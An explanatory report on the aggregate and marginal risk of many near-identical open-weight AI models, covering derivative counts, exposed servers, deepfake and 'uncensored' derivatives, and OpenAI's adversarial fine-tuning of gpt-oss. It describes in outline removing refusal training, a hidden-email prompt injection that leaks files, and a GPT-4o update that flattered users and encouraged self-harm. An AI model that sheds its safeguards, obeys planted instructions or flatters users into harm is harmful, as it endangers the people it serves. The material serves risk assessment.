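# Assessing the aggregate harm of many near-identical open AI models

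## What is the aggregate harm of near-identical open models?

### Open-weight models

An AI model of the kind behind chatbots and coding agents is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters. During training, the developer's computers repeatedly adjust these numbers against examples until the model gives useful answers. Anyone with the finished file and enough computing power can run the model. Copying the file costs next to nothing, even though *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that grew out of the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars.

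An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Examples include DeepSeek's R1, Alibaba's Qwen models, Meta's Llama models and OpenAI's gpt-oss. People often call these models "open source", but most of their developers don't release the training data or training code, and some attach conditions to the licence. These conditions are hard to enforce. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes that the licence forbade. The weights are what matter for assessing harm, because a person who has them can run the model, change it and pass it on.

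Developers have good reasons to publish weights. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own machines and keep patient records on site. Researchers can study the model's internals, and speakers of a language that commercial firms neglect can adapt it to their needs. Bengio and colleagues think these benefits may outweigh the added risk when a model is not capable enough to be dangerous. The benefits also grow with the number of copies, so a large number of copies is not evidence of harm.

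### Why nobody can recall a release

A company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it, as OpenAI did with its April 2025 update to GPT-4o. Outside evaluators found that the updated model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the earlier version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with the company's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, the largest public repository of AI models. If that model had had the same fault, OpenAI could have published a corrected version, but it could not have replaced the copies people had already downloaded.

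Take-downs still do some good because, as Bengio and colleagues note, many casual users never find another copy after a hosting site removes a model. But anyone who has saved the file can upload it elsewhere, and a correction reaches only those who choose to install it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, describes release as a one-way step, because a firm can open a closed model at any time but can never close an open one.

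The stock of available models therefore only grows, even if people stop using most of the old ones when better ones appear. It also follows that a developer's best chance to prevent harm is before publication. According to Tse and colleagues, Z.AI acted on this with GLM-5.3 by first having selected security partners examine the model in controlled settings, then widening access through its own service, and publishing the weights last. Once the weights are published, a developer can no longer control the model, or track how it is used, since nobody has to report what they do with a downloaded file.

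### Derivatives

A derivative is a model that someone makes from an existing one, called the base model. Hugging Face's guide to documenting models, *Model Cards*, lists four kinds. A finetune is a base model that someone has trained further, for instance on legal documents. A quantized model is a compressed copy that stores each weight less precisely so that it can run on cheaper hardware. A merge combines two or more models into one. An adapter is a small set of add-on weights. *AdapterHub* (2020) describes how the maker trains these weights while keeping the base model frozen, and how users then attach them to their own copy of the base model.

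Derivatives can have their own derivatives. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, traced 146 descendants of Granite 3.1, a language model that IBM had put on Hugging Face. Eighteen came directly from IBM's model, five of them finetunes and the rest quantized copies. Only two of the eighteen had further descendants, yet the tree ran to five generations. Developers outside IBM, many of them independent, made most of the descendants.

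Harm happens in deployments, which a count of models does not measure. A deployment is one running installation of a model, with its users and the tools it can operate. One derivative may have thousands of deployments and another none.

### Two ways to be near-identical

Two models are near-identical with respect to a harm when either can replace the other in the use that causes it. This can happen because both derive from the same base model, or because separate developers have built models with about the same ability.

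Separately trained open models can be near-identical for some uses and not for others, so their similarity has to be judged for each use. Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI compared it with three rival open-weight models: DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that on most of the biology tests, at least one rival already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. On a test of finding the error in a laboratory protocol, however, gpt-oss did significantly better than its rivals.

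The same caution applies to derivatives. Tse and colleagues report that even well-meant further training can weaken a model's safety behaviour, so two finetunes of one base model may be equally capable but respond differently to a dangerous request.

How models came to be alike matters because models built on the same base can inherit the same flaw. Suppose a clinic, a bank and a law firm buy assistants from three vendors who all used one base model. The base has a flaw: a certain sentence, hidden in an incoming email, makes the assistant send private files to the email's sender. An attacker who discovers this at the clinic can use it the same afternoon at the bank and the law firm. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when many installations fail together because they share a flaw. To estimate the harm, one would need to know how many deployments contain the flaw and how many of their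 owners will install a correction.

Suppose instead that the vendors had picked three separately trained models of equal ability. The hidden sentence may well work on only one of them, in which case variety would protect two of the customers. Variety wouldn't stop a fraudster who wants a model to write convincing letters, because he could use any of the three, and he would still have two if one developer had kept its weights private. For this kind of misuse, assessors need to find out how much any single release changes when substitutes are easy to download.

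Real cases involve both substitution and shared flaws. Derivatives of one base are also substitutes for each other, so deleting one harmful finetune may only move its users to another. Separately developed models can also share flaws. Bengio and colleagues warn that attackers may be able to study an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones. An estimate of aggregate harm has to account for both effects, which can change in different ways. Ten unrelated models are less likely to fail simultaneously than ten derivatives of one base, but they are just as useful to a determined abuser.

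### Aggregate harm, absolute risk and marginal risk

Risk usually means the probability of a harm combined with its severity. Three more terms distinguish the totals and differences that people mean by "the risk of open models."

In an invented example, 1,000 households a year lose money to a certain fraud before any capable AI model exists. Ten developers then publish near-identical models, one after another, and each release adds 30 households a year because it reaches new users. After the tenth release, the yearly total is 1,300.

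The absolute risk of this fraud is the full 1,300 expected victims a year, with nothing subtracted. The aggregate harm, meaning the total harm of one kind from all the models and deployments together, is 300 victims. Marginal risk is the difference from a baseline, so it has no value until someone states the baseline. The tenth release adds 30 victims if the baseline moves to include the models already available. If the baseline is fixed at the world before the first model, the difference is 300. Both figures are correct. The public faces the larger one after the tenth release, but the tenth developer is not responsible for all of it.

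Definitions of marginal risk differ in the baseline they use. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) defines marginal risk as a difference from a baseline and leaves the choice of baseline open. The glossary of Bengio and colleagues defines it as the increase beyond the risk that existing models or other technologies already pose, so the baseline changes as new ones appear. Two people who agree on every fact about a release can therefore report very different marginal risks.

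Percentages make the confusion worse. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating an increase in absolute terms, because 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more deaths from shark attacks. Percentages also make equal additions look smaller over time if each developer measures against the current total. In the invented fraud example, the first model's 30 victims were an increase of 3%, but the tenth model's 30 were an increase of about 2.4%, because the earlier models had raised the total.

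The constant figure of 30 is an assumption. If the tenth model only gave existing fraudsters another model to choose from, it would add no victims.

### Many small harms, or one very large one

Fraud is a diffuse harm, made up of many separate, limited injuries that add up. Bad medical advice and a chatbot's damage to a user's mental health are also diffuse harms. Williams and colleagues expect accidental harms like these two to grow with the number of people exposed. A second model with the same fault would therefore do more damage if it brought in new users, however closely it resembled the first. Diffuse harms leave traces that could be counted, but Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that systematic data on the frequency of AI-assisted fraud and blackmail are scarce, even though cases are well documented.

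Catastrophic harms, such as an attack with a biological weapon, add up differently, because the main concern is the chance that one happens at all. An attacker needs only one model that is good enough, so if one is already available, releasing an equally capable model may change very little. Williams and colleagues point out that this argument assumes the attacker knows about the existing model, can switch to it easily, and gains nothing from using two models together. They consider the first two assumptions questionable and the third unlikely to hold. A near-identical release may therefore still add to the risk of catastrophe. For example, a famous model may reach people who had never heard of an obscure one that could have helped them just as much.

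Harms such as fraud also leave more room for correction than a catastrophe does. A government that sees fraud losses climb can prevent some later losses by warning the public or pressing banks to check payments. A catastrophe may not be preceded by smaller events to learn from. Bengio and colleagues record that in 2025 several AI companies released new models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help towards a biological weapon. A company can tighten such safeguards on a model it hosts when the evidence improves, but it cannot add them to copies of a model whose weights it has published.

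### One decision, many models

A developer deciding whether to publish a single model or wait has its own test results but no control over what its rivals do. Özcan and colleagues observe that one company can freely release, after minimal evaluation, a model that another considers too dangerous to publish. The harm to the public depends on all of these models together, including those not yet published.

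There are good reasons to judge each release by what it adds. This focuses on what the developer can change, and withholding a model protects few people if an equal one is already in circulation. Williams and colleagues call the approach sensible in general, though they criticize using a competitor's model as the baseline. The problem arises when every developer reasons this way in turn. In the invented fraud example, each of the ten developers could truthfully report an increase of 30 victims on a base of a thousand or more, without anyone having made a decision about the combined increase of 300.

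OpenAI's Wallace and colleagues judged the marginal risk of gpt-oss to be small, which supported its release. In the same work, they advised developers of open-weight models to consider absolute risk as well, because a series of releases could bring capabilities to a dangerous level without any one clear jump. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adds that a shifting baseline may keep people from noticing the rise. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that taking existing models as the baseline could easily lead to exponential growth in risk. The argument doesn't depend on exponential growth, since ten equal steps are enough to turn 1,000 victims into 1,300. But it is based on how the method works, and the size of any real build-up has yet to be shown. Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases compound, and Tse and colleagues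 repeat the warning, but neither group estimates the size of the effect.

Environmental regulators faced the same difficulty long before AI developers did. A river may absorb the waste from any one factory, but the combined waste from forty, each with a valid permit, may kill its fish. Regulators responded with cumulative impact assessment, the study of a project's effects combined with those of other past, present and foreseeable activities. They have used it for decades, often with disappointing results.

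## How many derivatives are in use, and what harm has been traced to them?

The closest thing to a register of open-weight derivatives is the public catalogue on Hugging Face, where people who upload a derivative can declare which model they made it from. The catalogue is a fairly good record of what people have published, but nobody keeps a comparable record of which models they run. Research on harm is even patchier, since most studies count models that could do damage and very few identify anyone who was harmed.

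### Published derivatives

In 2025, Laufer and colleagues mapped all 1.86 million models then on Hugging Face by linking each finetune, quantized copy, adapter and merge to the parent its uploader had declared. Many families were broad and shallow, with many models derived directly from one popular base model, though some lines of descent ran to nearly 40 generations.

*Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (2026) uses a July 2025 snapshot of the same size and reports about 3.02 million declared links between parent and child models. That is more than the number of models in the snapshot, so it can't be a count of derivatives. A merge adds a link for each of its parents, but Laufer and colleagues found that merges are rare, so the records probably list many pairs more than once.

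By August 2026 Hugging Face's catalogue had grown to 2.96 million public repositories, each containing the page and files for one model, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a news summary of a report by Hugging Face. Constellation Research quotes the same report's counts for the largest families, 151,448 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models and 82,506 of Google's. Qwen's total was 2.6 times Meta's, so Meta's models had about 58,000. Derivatives of these three companies' models would make up roughly a tenth of all repositories. People were adding 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day.

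These totals depend heavily on what counts as a derivative. In March, Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 113,000 derivatives of Qwen, or more than 200,000 including every model with a Qwen tag. Rai (2026) reports in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* that Alibaba claimed over 300,000 in August, about twice Hugging Face's figure for that month. Alibaba may have included models on other sites, or models that merely mention Qwen.

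Many derivatives also differ little from the original model. The AI Wire reports 28,531 conversions of Qwen models into one popular compressed format, of which Alibaba's own team had published 54. Other people made the rest, often by running the same conversion on the same file. For most kinds of misuse, such copies are nearly identical. A thousand of them make the model more convenient to use and may bring in some new users who lacked the hardware for the original, but they add hardly any ability.

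### Uploads, downloads, deployments and users

An upload is one published model, and most uploads are rarely downloaded. According to The AI Wire, 1.5% of repositories, or about 44,000, account for 99.2% of downloads, and 85.6% have ever had fewer than 200 downloads. Hugging Face's March report put the share with fewer than 200 at about half. The catalogue cannot have changed that much in five months, so the two reports must have counted differently.

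A download is one transfer of a file, so download counts can be far higher or lower than the number of users. A software company's testing system may download the same model every time an engineer changes a line of code, and Hugging Face acknowledges that such automated traffic inflates the figures for small models. A bank, by contrast, may download a model once and copy it to hundreds of its machines.

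Published download totals are hard to reconcile even with each other. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) compiled the weekly history of 851,000 models from June 2020 to August 2025 and arrived at 2.2 billion downloads. The AI Wire reports 1.55 billion in the first seven months of 2026 for a single small model that turns text into numbers for search engines. Growth is unlikely to explain the whole discrepancy. Models with under a billion parameters account for 83% of all-time downloads and those above 100 billion for 1%, so download counts mostly reflect models too weak to matter for the gravest harms.

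These counts are an even less reliable guide to the number of deployments, and less reliable still for the number of users, since one deployment may serve a single hobbyist or all the customers of an online shop. Many people use open-weight models through a company that hosts them, without downloading anything. According to The AI Wire, Hugging Face cautions that its data cover neither this hosted use nor private deployments.

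Public attention doesn't show how much a model is used either. Hugging Face estimates that active engagement with an open model lasts about six weeks on average, yet 13 of the 25 most downloaded models in 2026 dated from 2022. *The Brief and Wondrous Life of Open Models* (Choksi, Mandel and Benthall, 2025) collected 1.12 million models and found that only 8.5% had ever received a comment or a proposed change. Someone who finds a fault in an old derivative will often have no community to warn, even if thousands of machines still run it.

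### Servers that anyone can reach

Researchers can directly observe a small part of the world's deployments. Ollama is a free program that runs open-weight models on a person's own computer. It normally accepts requests only from that computer, but several common ways of installing it let anyone on the internet use it without a password. A scanner can then try every public address and retrieve a list of models from each server that responds.

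*Ollama in the Wild* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) counted open Ollama servers daily from February 2025 to February 2026. It found 10,473 on the first day and 16,059 on the last. Over the year it recorded 152,137 different addresses, more than a quarter of them on only one day. *Silent Brothers*, by the security research team SentinelLABS and the scanning firm Censys, recorded 175,108 over 293 days, with a persistent core of about 23,000. These totals are cumulative, and the number of servers open at any one time was closer to 16,000. Both studies counted internet addresses, so a home connection whose address changes can appear as several servers over the year.

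Both teams found the same few model families nearly everywhere. Llama models made up 46% of the installed models that Xu and colleagues observed, and the Qwen2 family made up another 21%. SentinelLABS found that Llama, Qwen2 and Google's Gemma2 were the top three families under every weighting it tried, and that 48% of hosts used the same compression format. It warns that, with so little variety, a single flaw could affect many hosts at once. However, the most common single model in the year-long scan had only 135 million parameters and was far too weak to help with anything difficult, so an assessor would have to weight deployments by ability before adding them up.

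The scans also give some evidence of how quickly owners install corrections. Xu and colleagues tracked servers running versions of Ollama, a program that runs models, with five known security flaws. By the end of the period, between 0.43% and 2.90% of those addresses had moved to a corrected version, while 30% to 65% were no longer visible to the scans. Some owners of the missing servers may have installed the correction and blocked outside access at the same time. A corrected model is a larger download than a corrected version of Ollama and gets less publicity, so there is little reason to expect owners to install it more readily.

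Xu and colleagues read the lists of installed models but did not query the models, so their data show which models were deployed, not how people used them. SentinelLABS's data give slightly more indication of purpose. Almost half of the hosts it found advertised models that could operate other software, which would make a hijacked server more dangerous. At least 201 hosts, about one in 900, had a standard instruction telling the model to ignore its safety rules. This count is a minimum because the team could see only the instructions that servers disclosed.

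### Images of real people and of children

The clearest signs of harmful purpose come from image models. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) analyses the descriptions of model variants on two popular repositories and identifies almost 35,000 made to generate deepfakes, meaning fabricated pictures of identifiable people without their consent. Of these, 96% targeted women, and many descriptions indicated that the variant was meant for sexual images. The variants were available even though they violated the hosting sites' terms of service. Many were adapters, which hobbyists can train on a home computer.

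This is evidence that these variants are available, but it does not include how many pictures people made or how many women they harmed, and several variants may depict the same woman. Unlike a general-purpose model that someone might misuse, an adapter of this kind targets a named woman from the start. Publishing it arguably wrongs her even if nobody downloads it.

For child sexual abuse imagery, there is evidence of actual use. Casper and colleagues, citing 2024 work by the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove such imagery online, and other research, report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic material of this kind. Making these images is itself harmful, whatever their maker does with them next. However, the finding does not include the number of images made with any base model or derivative, so an assessor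 could not use it to work out how much less material there would be if a particular derivative had never appeared.

Of the harms in this section, abuse imagery is the most firmly linked to derivatives specifically. Offenders might have caused the other harms with the unmodified base model or a closed product. Modified models are prominent in abuse imagery, which suggests that the modification matters to the people who make this imagery.

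### Text models that no longer refuse

Developers train chat models to refuse dangerous requests. Anyone with some skill can undo that training in an open-weight model and publish the result, usually labeled "uncensored". Some users want these models for innocent reasons, such as writing a murderer's confession for a novel or asking routine security-testing questions that sound like an attack.

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 original models whose makers had deliberately removed safety behaviour, 547 merges and 8,164 compressed copies for the period from January 2024 to early March 2026. Together these are about half a percent of the models on Hugging Face. The team searched the repository for telltale keywords, crawled the accounts of known makers, and used OpenAI's GPT-5 to sort the 17,727 candidates. After a program that automates the removal appeared in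 late 2025, the number of new originals rose from about 89 a month to about 338.

At least 1,055 accounts made originals, most of them only one, while three accounts produced 52% of the compressed copies. Those copies stay up when a hosting site removes the original. The site could still reach about half of them by acting against those three accounts, at least until others started making copies in their place.

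An earlier study, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), identified a similar number of uncensored models, 11,598, but it defined them differently, including any model that lacks safeguards. The two studies' counts therefore can't show a trend. The earlier study's most downloaded example is an ordinary base model whose developer never built in moderation, and most of its more than 19 million downloads came from people with no interest in uncensored models.

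Both studies show that altered models are easy to find. 10a Labs also measured uptake by searching a public code-sharing site for applications that use or recommend these models, and found 1,643. It judged 25% of them explicitly malicious, meaning their makers designed them for hacking, fraud, malware or content that exploits the missing safeguards. The other 75% could serve malicious or legitimate purposes. The presence of an application's code on a public site doesn't show that it has caused harm, because many such projects are never used by anyone but their author.

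New applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 by late 2025. The acceleration began months before the surge in altered models, and 10a Labs links it to the models becoming easier to install. One family of altered models powered 30% of the applications. If that pattern holds generally, a hundred more near-identical uploads would add little to use, while one convenient package could add a good deal. However, the evidence is only that easier installation and faster growth came at about the same time, and applications also multiplied in those years for reasons unrelated to safeguards.

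### Services built on altered models

Lin and colleagues studied services that let people use uncensored models without technical skill. They drew 188 web applications from seven directories of AI products and found that 52 ran on uncensored models. These services offered sexual role-play, unrestricted chat, and help with hacking and writing malicious code. Some of the role-play involved children. One service reportedly had more than 14,000 active users, many of them paying $19.99 a month. At least a quarter of the open models behind these services were used in violation of their licence terms.

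The researchers also examined three underground forums and found 32 listings about uncensored models, in which experienced members taught newcomers how to build cheap alternatives to the malicious chatbots that criminals sell. This is good evidence that people with criminal aims use these models. The small number of listings is a poor measure of how much they use them, because readership can vary widely between listings and criminals have good reason to keep successful methods private.

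The services and forums do not provide a count of victims. To connect a fraud to a derivative, an investigator would need the fraudulent message, proof that a model wrote it, and a way to tell which model. Police may find all three on a seized computer, but usually the victim has only a persuasive email. Research on fraud and hacking has therefore found altered models among offenders' tools but has not measured the resulting losses.

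### Tracing a model back to its base

Most counts of derivatives rely on uploaders to declare which model theirs was built from. These declarations are easy to collect but only as reliable as the people who make them. Laufer and colleagues could include only relationships that uploaders had recorded. They also had to treat different sizes of the same developer's model as unrelated bases, so their map places two Qwen models from one team in separate families, even though both were probably trained on much the same data.

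A derivative's documentation averages about half the length of its parent's, and about 30% of derivatives have documentation marked as automatically generated. In roughly 15% of parent-child pairs the licence had changed, most often towards fewer restrictions and sometimes apparently in breach of the original terms. Records within a family are still similar, but siblings' records resemble each other more than they resemble their parent's. A researcher who matched models by description alone could therefore place one in the right family and still get its ancestry wrong.

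Lin and colleagues used declared links to infer what uploaders had left out. They built a graph of 17,104 models and their datasets, labelled a small set by hand, and trained a program to spread the labels along the links. For example, a model finetuned on a dataset known to be toxic is probably uncensored, even if its description doesn't mention it. They then tested a random sample of 84 models that the program had flagged, and all 84 were uncensored. That result is still compatible with a true error rate of up to about 3.5%. The test also didn't measure how many uncensored models the program missed, or check which models the flagged ones were derived from.

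Comparing models' weights can reveal undeclared relationships between them. Finetuning usually changes each weight only slightly, so two derivatives of the same base have much more similar weights than two models trained separately. Working out which of two models came first is harder, because the distance between their weights is the same in both directions. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) attempts to reconstruct the whole sequence of finetuning steps, assuming that every finetune has exactly one parent and that no model in the tree is missing.

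Real families often break both assumptions, because merged models have several parents and some models disappear. One account that 10a Labs had credited with 936 compressed copies of uncensored models was gone from the repository, along with its models, by the time the team reported. Developers also keep intermediate versions private. A method designed for a complete tree must then attach a model whose parent is missing to another relative, which may be a grandparent or a sibling. Heavy retraining also weakens the numerical resemblance between related models, and someone who wants to hide a model's origin can weaken it deliberately.

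An investigator who can reach a service but not its files has to rely on its answers. The investigator can put the same questions to the service and to a set of known models, then compare the wording or, where the service discloses them, the probabilities it assigns to each next word. A developer can also plant a fingerprint before release by training the model to give an odd reply to a secret question. Both methods work best for identifying the model's family, because derivatives inherit their base model's response patterns. Further training can blur those patterns or erase a planted reply, and the operator's hidden instructions can change the style of every answer. False matches are also possible, because developers often train new models on the output of other developers' models, and the new models pick up their phrasing.

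All of this requires being able to question the model repeatedly. An investigator who has only a single phishing email or forum post has far less to compare, and the person who sent or posted it may have edited it first.

### Private deployments and unreported incidents

Xu and colleagues could detect only servers that ran one program, on its default setting, at an ordinary public address. Their scan did not cover other popular programs for running models, or anything behind a firewall or a password. It would miss a hospital that installs a model properly inside its own network, and a fraud gang that takes the same precautions. The servers that scanners can reach belong disproportionately to people who made a mistake or didn't care, so they are a poor basis for estimating the rest. Nobody has established whether the 16,000 visible servers are a tenth of all self-hosted deployments or a thousandth.

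People also share copies outside the catalogue that researchers watch. Lin and colleagues found that a third of the uncensored models they studied were on at least one of five other platforms. Files that people pass between private machines leave no public trace.

Incident reports might have filled part of this gap, but usually nobody is in a position to write one. A company that runs a closed model can search its own logs after a crime and sometimes identify the account. Only the operator of a self-hosted model could have logs, and in the worst cases the operator is the offender. Victims rarely know that a model was involved. Even where the law requires developers to report serious incidents, they can report only those they hear about. SentinelLABS could not classify the network behind 16% to 19% of the hosts it found, depending on the method, so even a researcher who finds a dangerous server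 may have nobody to notify.

A useful incident record would name the harm, the derivative, its base model and how the offender ran it. With enough such records, assessors could learn which model families recur. They still could not calculate the rate of harm per deployment without knowing how many private deployments there are.

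## How is the marginal risk of an open release assessed?

A developer has to decide whether to publish a model before the public has used it, so even perfect incident records would come too late. Assessors can, however, estimate beforehand how much difference the release would make. Many build on *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, a position paper by 25 researchers from universities, companies and non-profit groups. In it, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) considered deliberate misuse and asked what open models add to the risk from closed models, from older technology such as web search, or from another stated reference point.

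### Six steps

The procedure comes from threat modelling, which security engineers use to work out who might attack a system and how. For each kind of misuse, an assessor should:

1. name the threat, including who would carry it out, how, and with what resources;
2. describe the risk that exists without open models;
3. describe the existing defences, such as spam filters or criminal law;
4. gather evidence of what open models add, given that risk and those defences;
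5. judge how easily people could defend against the addition;
6. state the uncertainties and assumptions.

The second and third steps keep an assessor from counting an old harm as a new one. If email filters catch phishing messages whether a person or a model wrote them, a model that writes them adds less risk than its skill would suggest. The fifth step accounts for how people respond to new threats, sometimes with the help of the same models.

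Kapoor and colleagues applied all six steps to two misuses. One was automated vulnerability detection, the use of software to find security flaws in other software. Potential attackers range from lone hackers to state-sponsored teams. They had plenty of tools before language models, including fuzzers, which feed a program unexpected input until something breaks, and free attack kits such as Metasploit. They also have an advantage because an attacker needs only one usable flaw, while a defender has to guard against all of them. But defenders can run the same tools first, many companies pay outsiders to report flaws, and a well-built network has several layers of protection.

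The researchers knew of no case in which malicious users had automated this work with an open model. Sellers on the dark web advertised such tools, but it was unclear which models the tools ran on. Closed models weren't clearly safer either. Their developers can monitor customers but may not be able to pick out the criminals, because honest security engineers also search code for flaws. Defenders were already using language models to extend the coverage of a popular fuzzer. The researchers concluded that the marginal risk was low.

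They also said that this conclusion depended on defenders keeping better access than attackers to the best tools and investing in using them, and on model improvements not dramatically shifting the balance between attack and defence. Anyone who reuses the 2024 conclusion has to check whether those assumptions still hold.

Their other example, fabricated sexual images of real people, led to the opposite conclusion. Photo editing and face-swapping software had made such images possible for years, but open image models could be trained to depict a particular person and then used by people with no special skill. The researchers judged the marginal risk considerable and good defences hard to find. Nobody can recall the weights in either case, but the marginal risks differed, so a single verdict on open models would have been wrong about one of them.

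### Why the evidence fell short

The same researchers scored seven earlier studies against the six steps, each study covering a different misuse, and found six of the studies incomplete. One had shown that open models could give accurate information about pathogens capable of causing a pandemic. Much the same information was already on the internet, so the study had not established an increase in risk. Two other studies from early 2024 had found that language models did not significantly improve access to the information needed for a biological attack, compared with the internet alone.

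Kapoor and colleagues point out that an incomplete study isn't necessarily wrong. They found that, for most misuses, nobody had measured the marginal risk properly. This doesn't show that the risk is low, although people who favour open release sometimes treat it as if it does.

The most direct way to assess marginal risk is an uplift study, in which researchers compare how well people do a task with an AI model and with a baseline such as ordinary internet access. Developers have relied more on testing the models themselves. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), Meta's assessors tested an open coding model. They combined public tests of biological and chemical knowledge with private ones, some closely matched to the work of making harmful agents, and concluded that open release was unlikely to add to the risk of a catastrophe. Such tests are quicker than experiments with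 people, but assessors must infer from a model's score what a person could do with the model.

That inference depends on the user, because a model that tells a trained virologist nothing new might still help a novice a great deal. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, found that assessments routinely describe the attacker only vaguely, and proposed that developers specify six things before testing: the attacker's technical skill, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. These details would make the first of the six steps more specific. Tse and colleagues observed in 2026 that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with existing alternatives, and Casper and colleagues considered it unclear how much risk open models add compared with closed ones.

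### Adoption by governments

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI asked the Commerce Department to report on the risks and benefits of powerful models with widely available weights. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) prepared the report. It received 332 public comments and found general agreement that it should look at marginal risks and benefits. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) counted a risk as marginal only if it was greater with open weights than with closed ones, greater than the risk from other technology or from less powerful AI models, and additional to the risk from weights already in circulation.

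These conditions exclude many harms. For example, if open and closed models contributed equally to a rise in fraud, the rise would fail the first condition, however large it was. This is because NTIA was choosing among policies for open weights, and a rule that applied only to them would not reduce the closed models' share of the fraud. The third condition exists because a ban on publishing weights works best on models whose weights are not yet public.

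NTIA also warned that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model, and that governments should manage the risks of both. A finding of low marginal risk is therefore a reason not to single out open weights for restriction, but it does not establish that the model is safe.

NTIA acknowledged that researchers mostly study models that are already public, so the evidence that would justify holding a model back may appear only after its release. In July 2024, the agency considered the evidence too weak either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It recommended that the government collect better evidence, prepare to act, and track how long open models take to match the abilities of leading closed ones. That delay can serve as a warning period, because a closed model's current abilities give some idea of what open models will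 soon be able to do.

By early 2025, experts from many countries broadly agreed that openness should be judged by its marginal risk, usually measured against closed models or existing non-AI technology. Bengio and colleagues retained the concept in 2026. According to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), an economic analysis of decisions to publish or withhold weights, draft guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also calls for attention to marginal risk.

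### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI's August 2025 study of gpt-oss, by Wallace and colleagues, is among the most detailed public examples of a developer applying the method to its own release. Earlier developers of open models had often reported how reliably their models refused dangerous requests. Wallace and colleagues considered this inadequate because anyone with the weights can train the refusals away. They tried to build the most dangerous version of gpt-oss that a capable adversary could make, and tested both that version and the original.

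The imagined adversary had technical expertise, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data, and millions of dollars to spend on computing, but could not build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. This assumption matters because an adversary able to do so would have little need for OpenAI's weights.

The team first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which cut refusals to nearly zero without reducing its general ability. The team then trained one version on biology, with a web browser, and another on hacking puzzles that require breaking into a deliberately flawed program. It did not try to maximize the third danger that OpenAI tracks, a model's ability to speed up AI research, because gpt-oss was far from the company's threshold and a little extra training seemed unlikely to get it there.

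The team compared gpt-oss with the three rival open-weight models, from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, which showed what it would add to the open models already available. They also compared it with o3, a closed OpenAI model, for a rough indication of whether gpt-oss was dangerous in itself. OpenAI had already placed o3 below its "High" level of capability. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help to create a known biological threat.

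In biology, the altered gpt-oss scored one point above o3 on one of OpenAI's four tests and below it on the other three. The biosecurity non-profit SecureBio helped run four more tests. On average, the altered model did about as well as o3 on these, and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1-0528 with a browser. It answered written questions well but was worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. The team concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability to what open models already offered.

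In cybersecurity, the extra training barely helped. Scores on professional-level puzzles rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. In five simulated computer networks, no model, including o3, completed an attack without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management and giving up too early, which training on hacking did little to fix.

An attacker can also simply try again. To estimate how much this would help, the team fitted a curve for the percentage of puzzles that the model would solve within *k* attempts:

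solved = 100 × (1 − (1 − *p*)^(*k*^*α*))

Here *p* is the chance of success on one attempt, and *α* accounts for the tendency of repeated attempts to fail in the same way. If every attempt were independent, *α* would be 1; a lower value means each retry adds less. The fitted curve reached 75% at 367 attempts. Someone using a private machine to search public code for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but on a live network they would probably reveal the attacker.

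Only the biology tests compared gpt-oss with other open models. The cyber tests showed that it was not very good at hacking by the standards of the time, which is a reason to think its release would do little harm, but they did not measure how much it added to what existing open models could already do.

Even there, the comparison was uneven because the team did not give the rivals the same malicious training. It therefore probably underestimated what an adversary could do with them and made gpt-oss's lead look larger than it was. Other limits could have hidden some of gpt-oss's potential. There was fairly little specialist training data, the supporting software was simple, and an adversary might gain something by training the model on the hazardous biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out. Most tests were harmless stand-ins for dangerous work, and some had error margins several points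 wide. The baseline also changed during the study, as Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out too late to be included in SecureBio's tests.

Wallace and colleagues also acknowledged that they had treated test scores as the only difference between models. A model that is easier to retrain or cheaper to run could add more risk than another with the same score. This omission is serious for near-identical models, because they may differ mostly in how convenient they are to use.

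OpenAI concluded that the marginal risk of releasing gpt-oss was small because the model had limited ability and comparable open models existed. OpenAI was assessing its own product, but it disclosed the assessment's methods and limits, so outsiders can see where the conclusion is weakest.

### Open models since then

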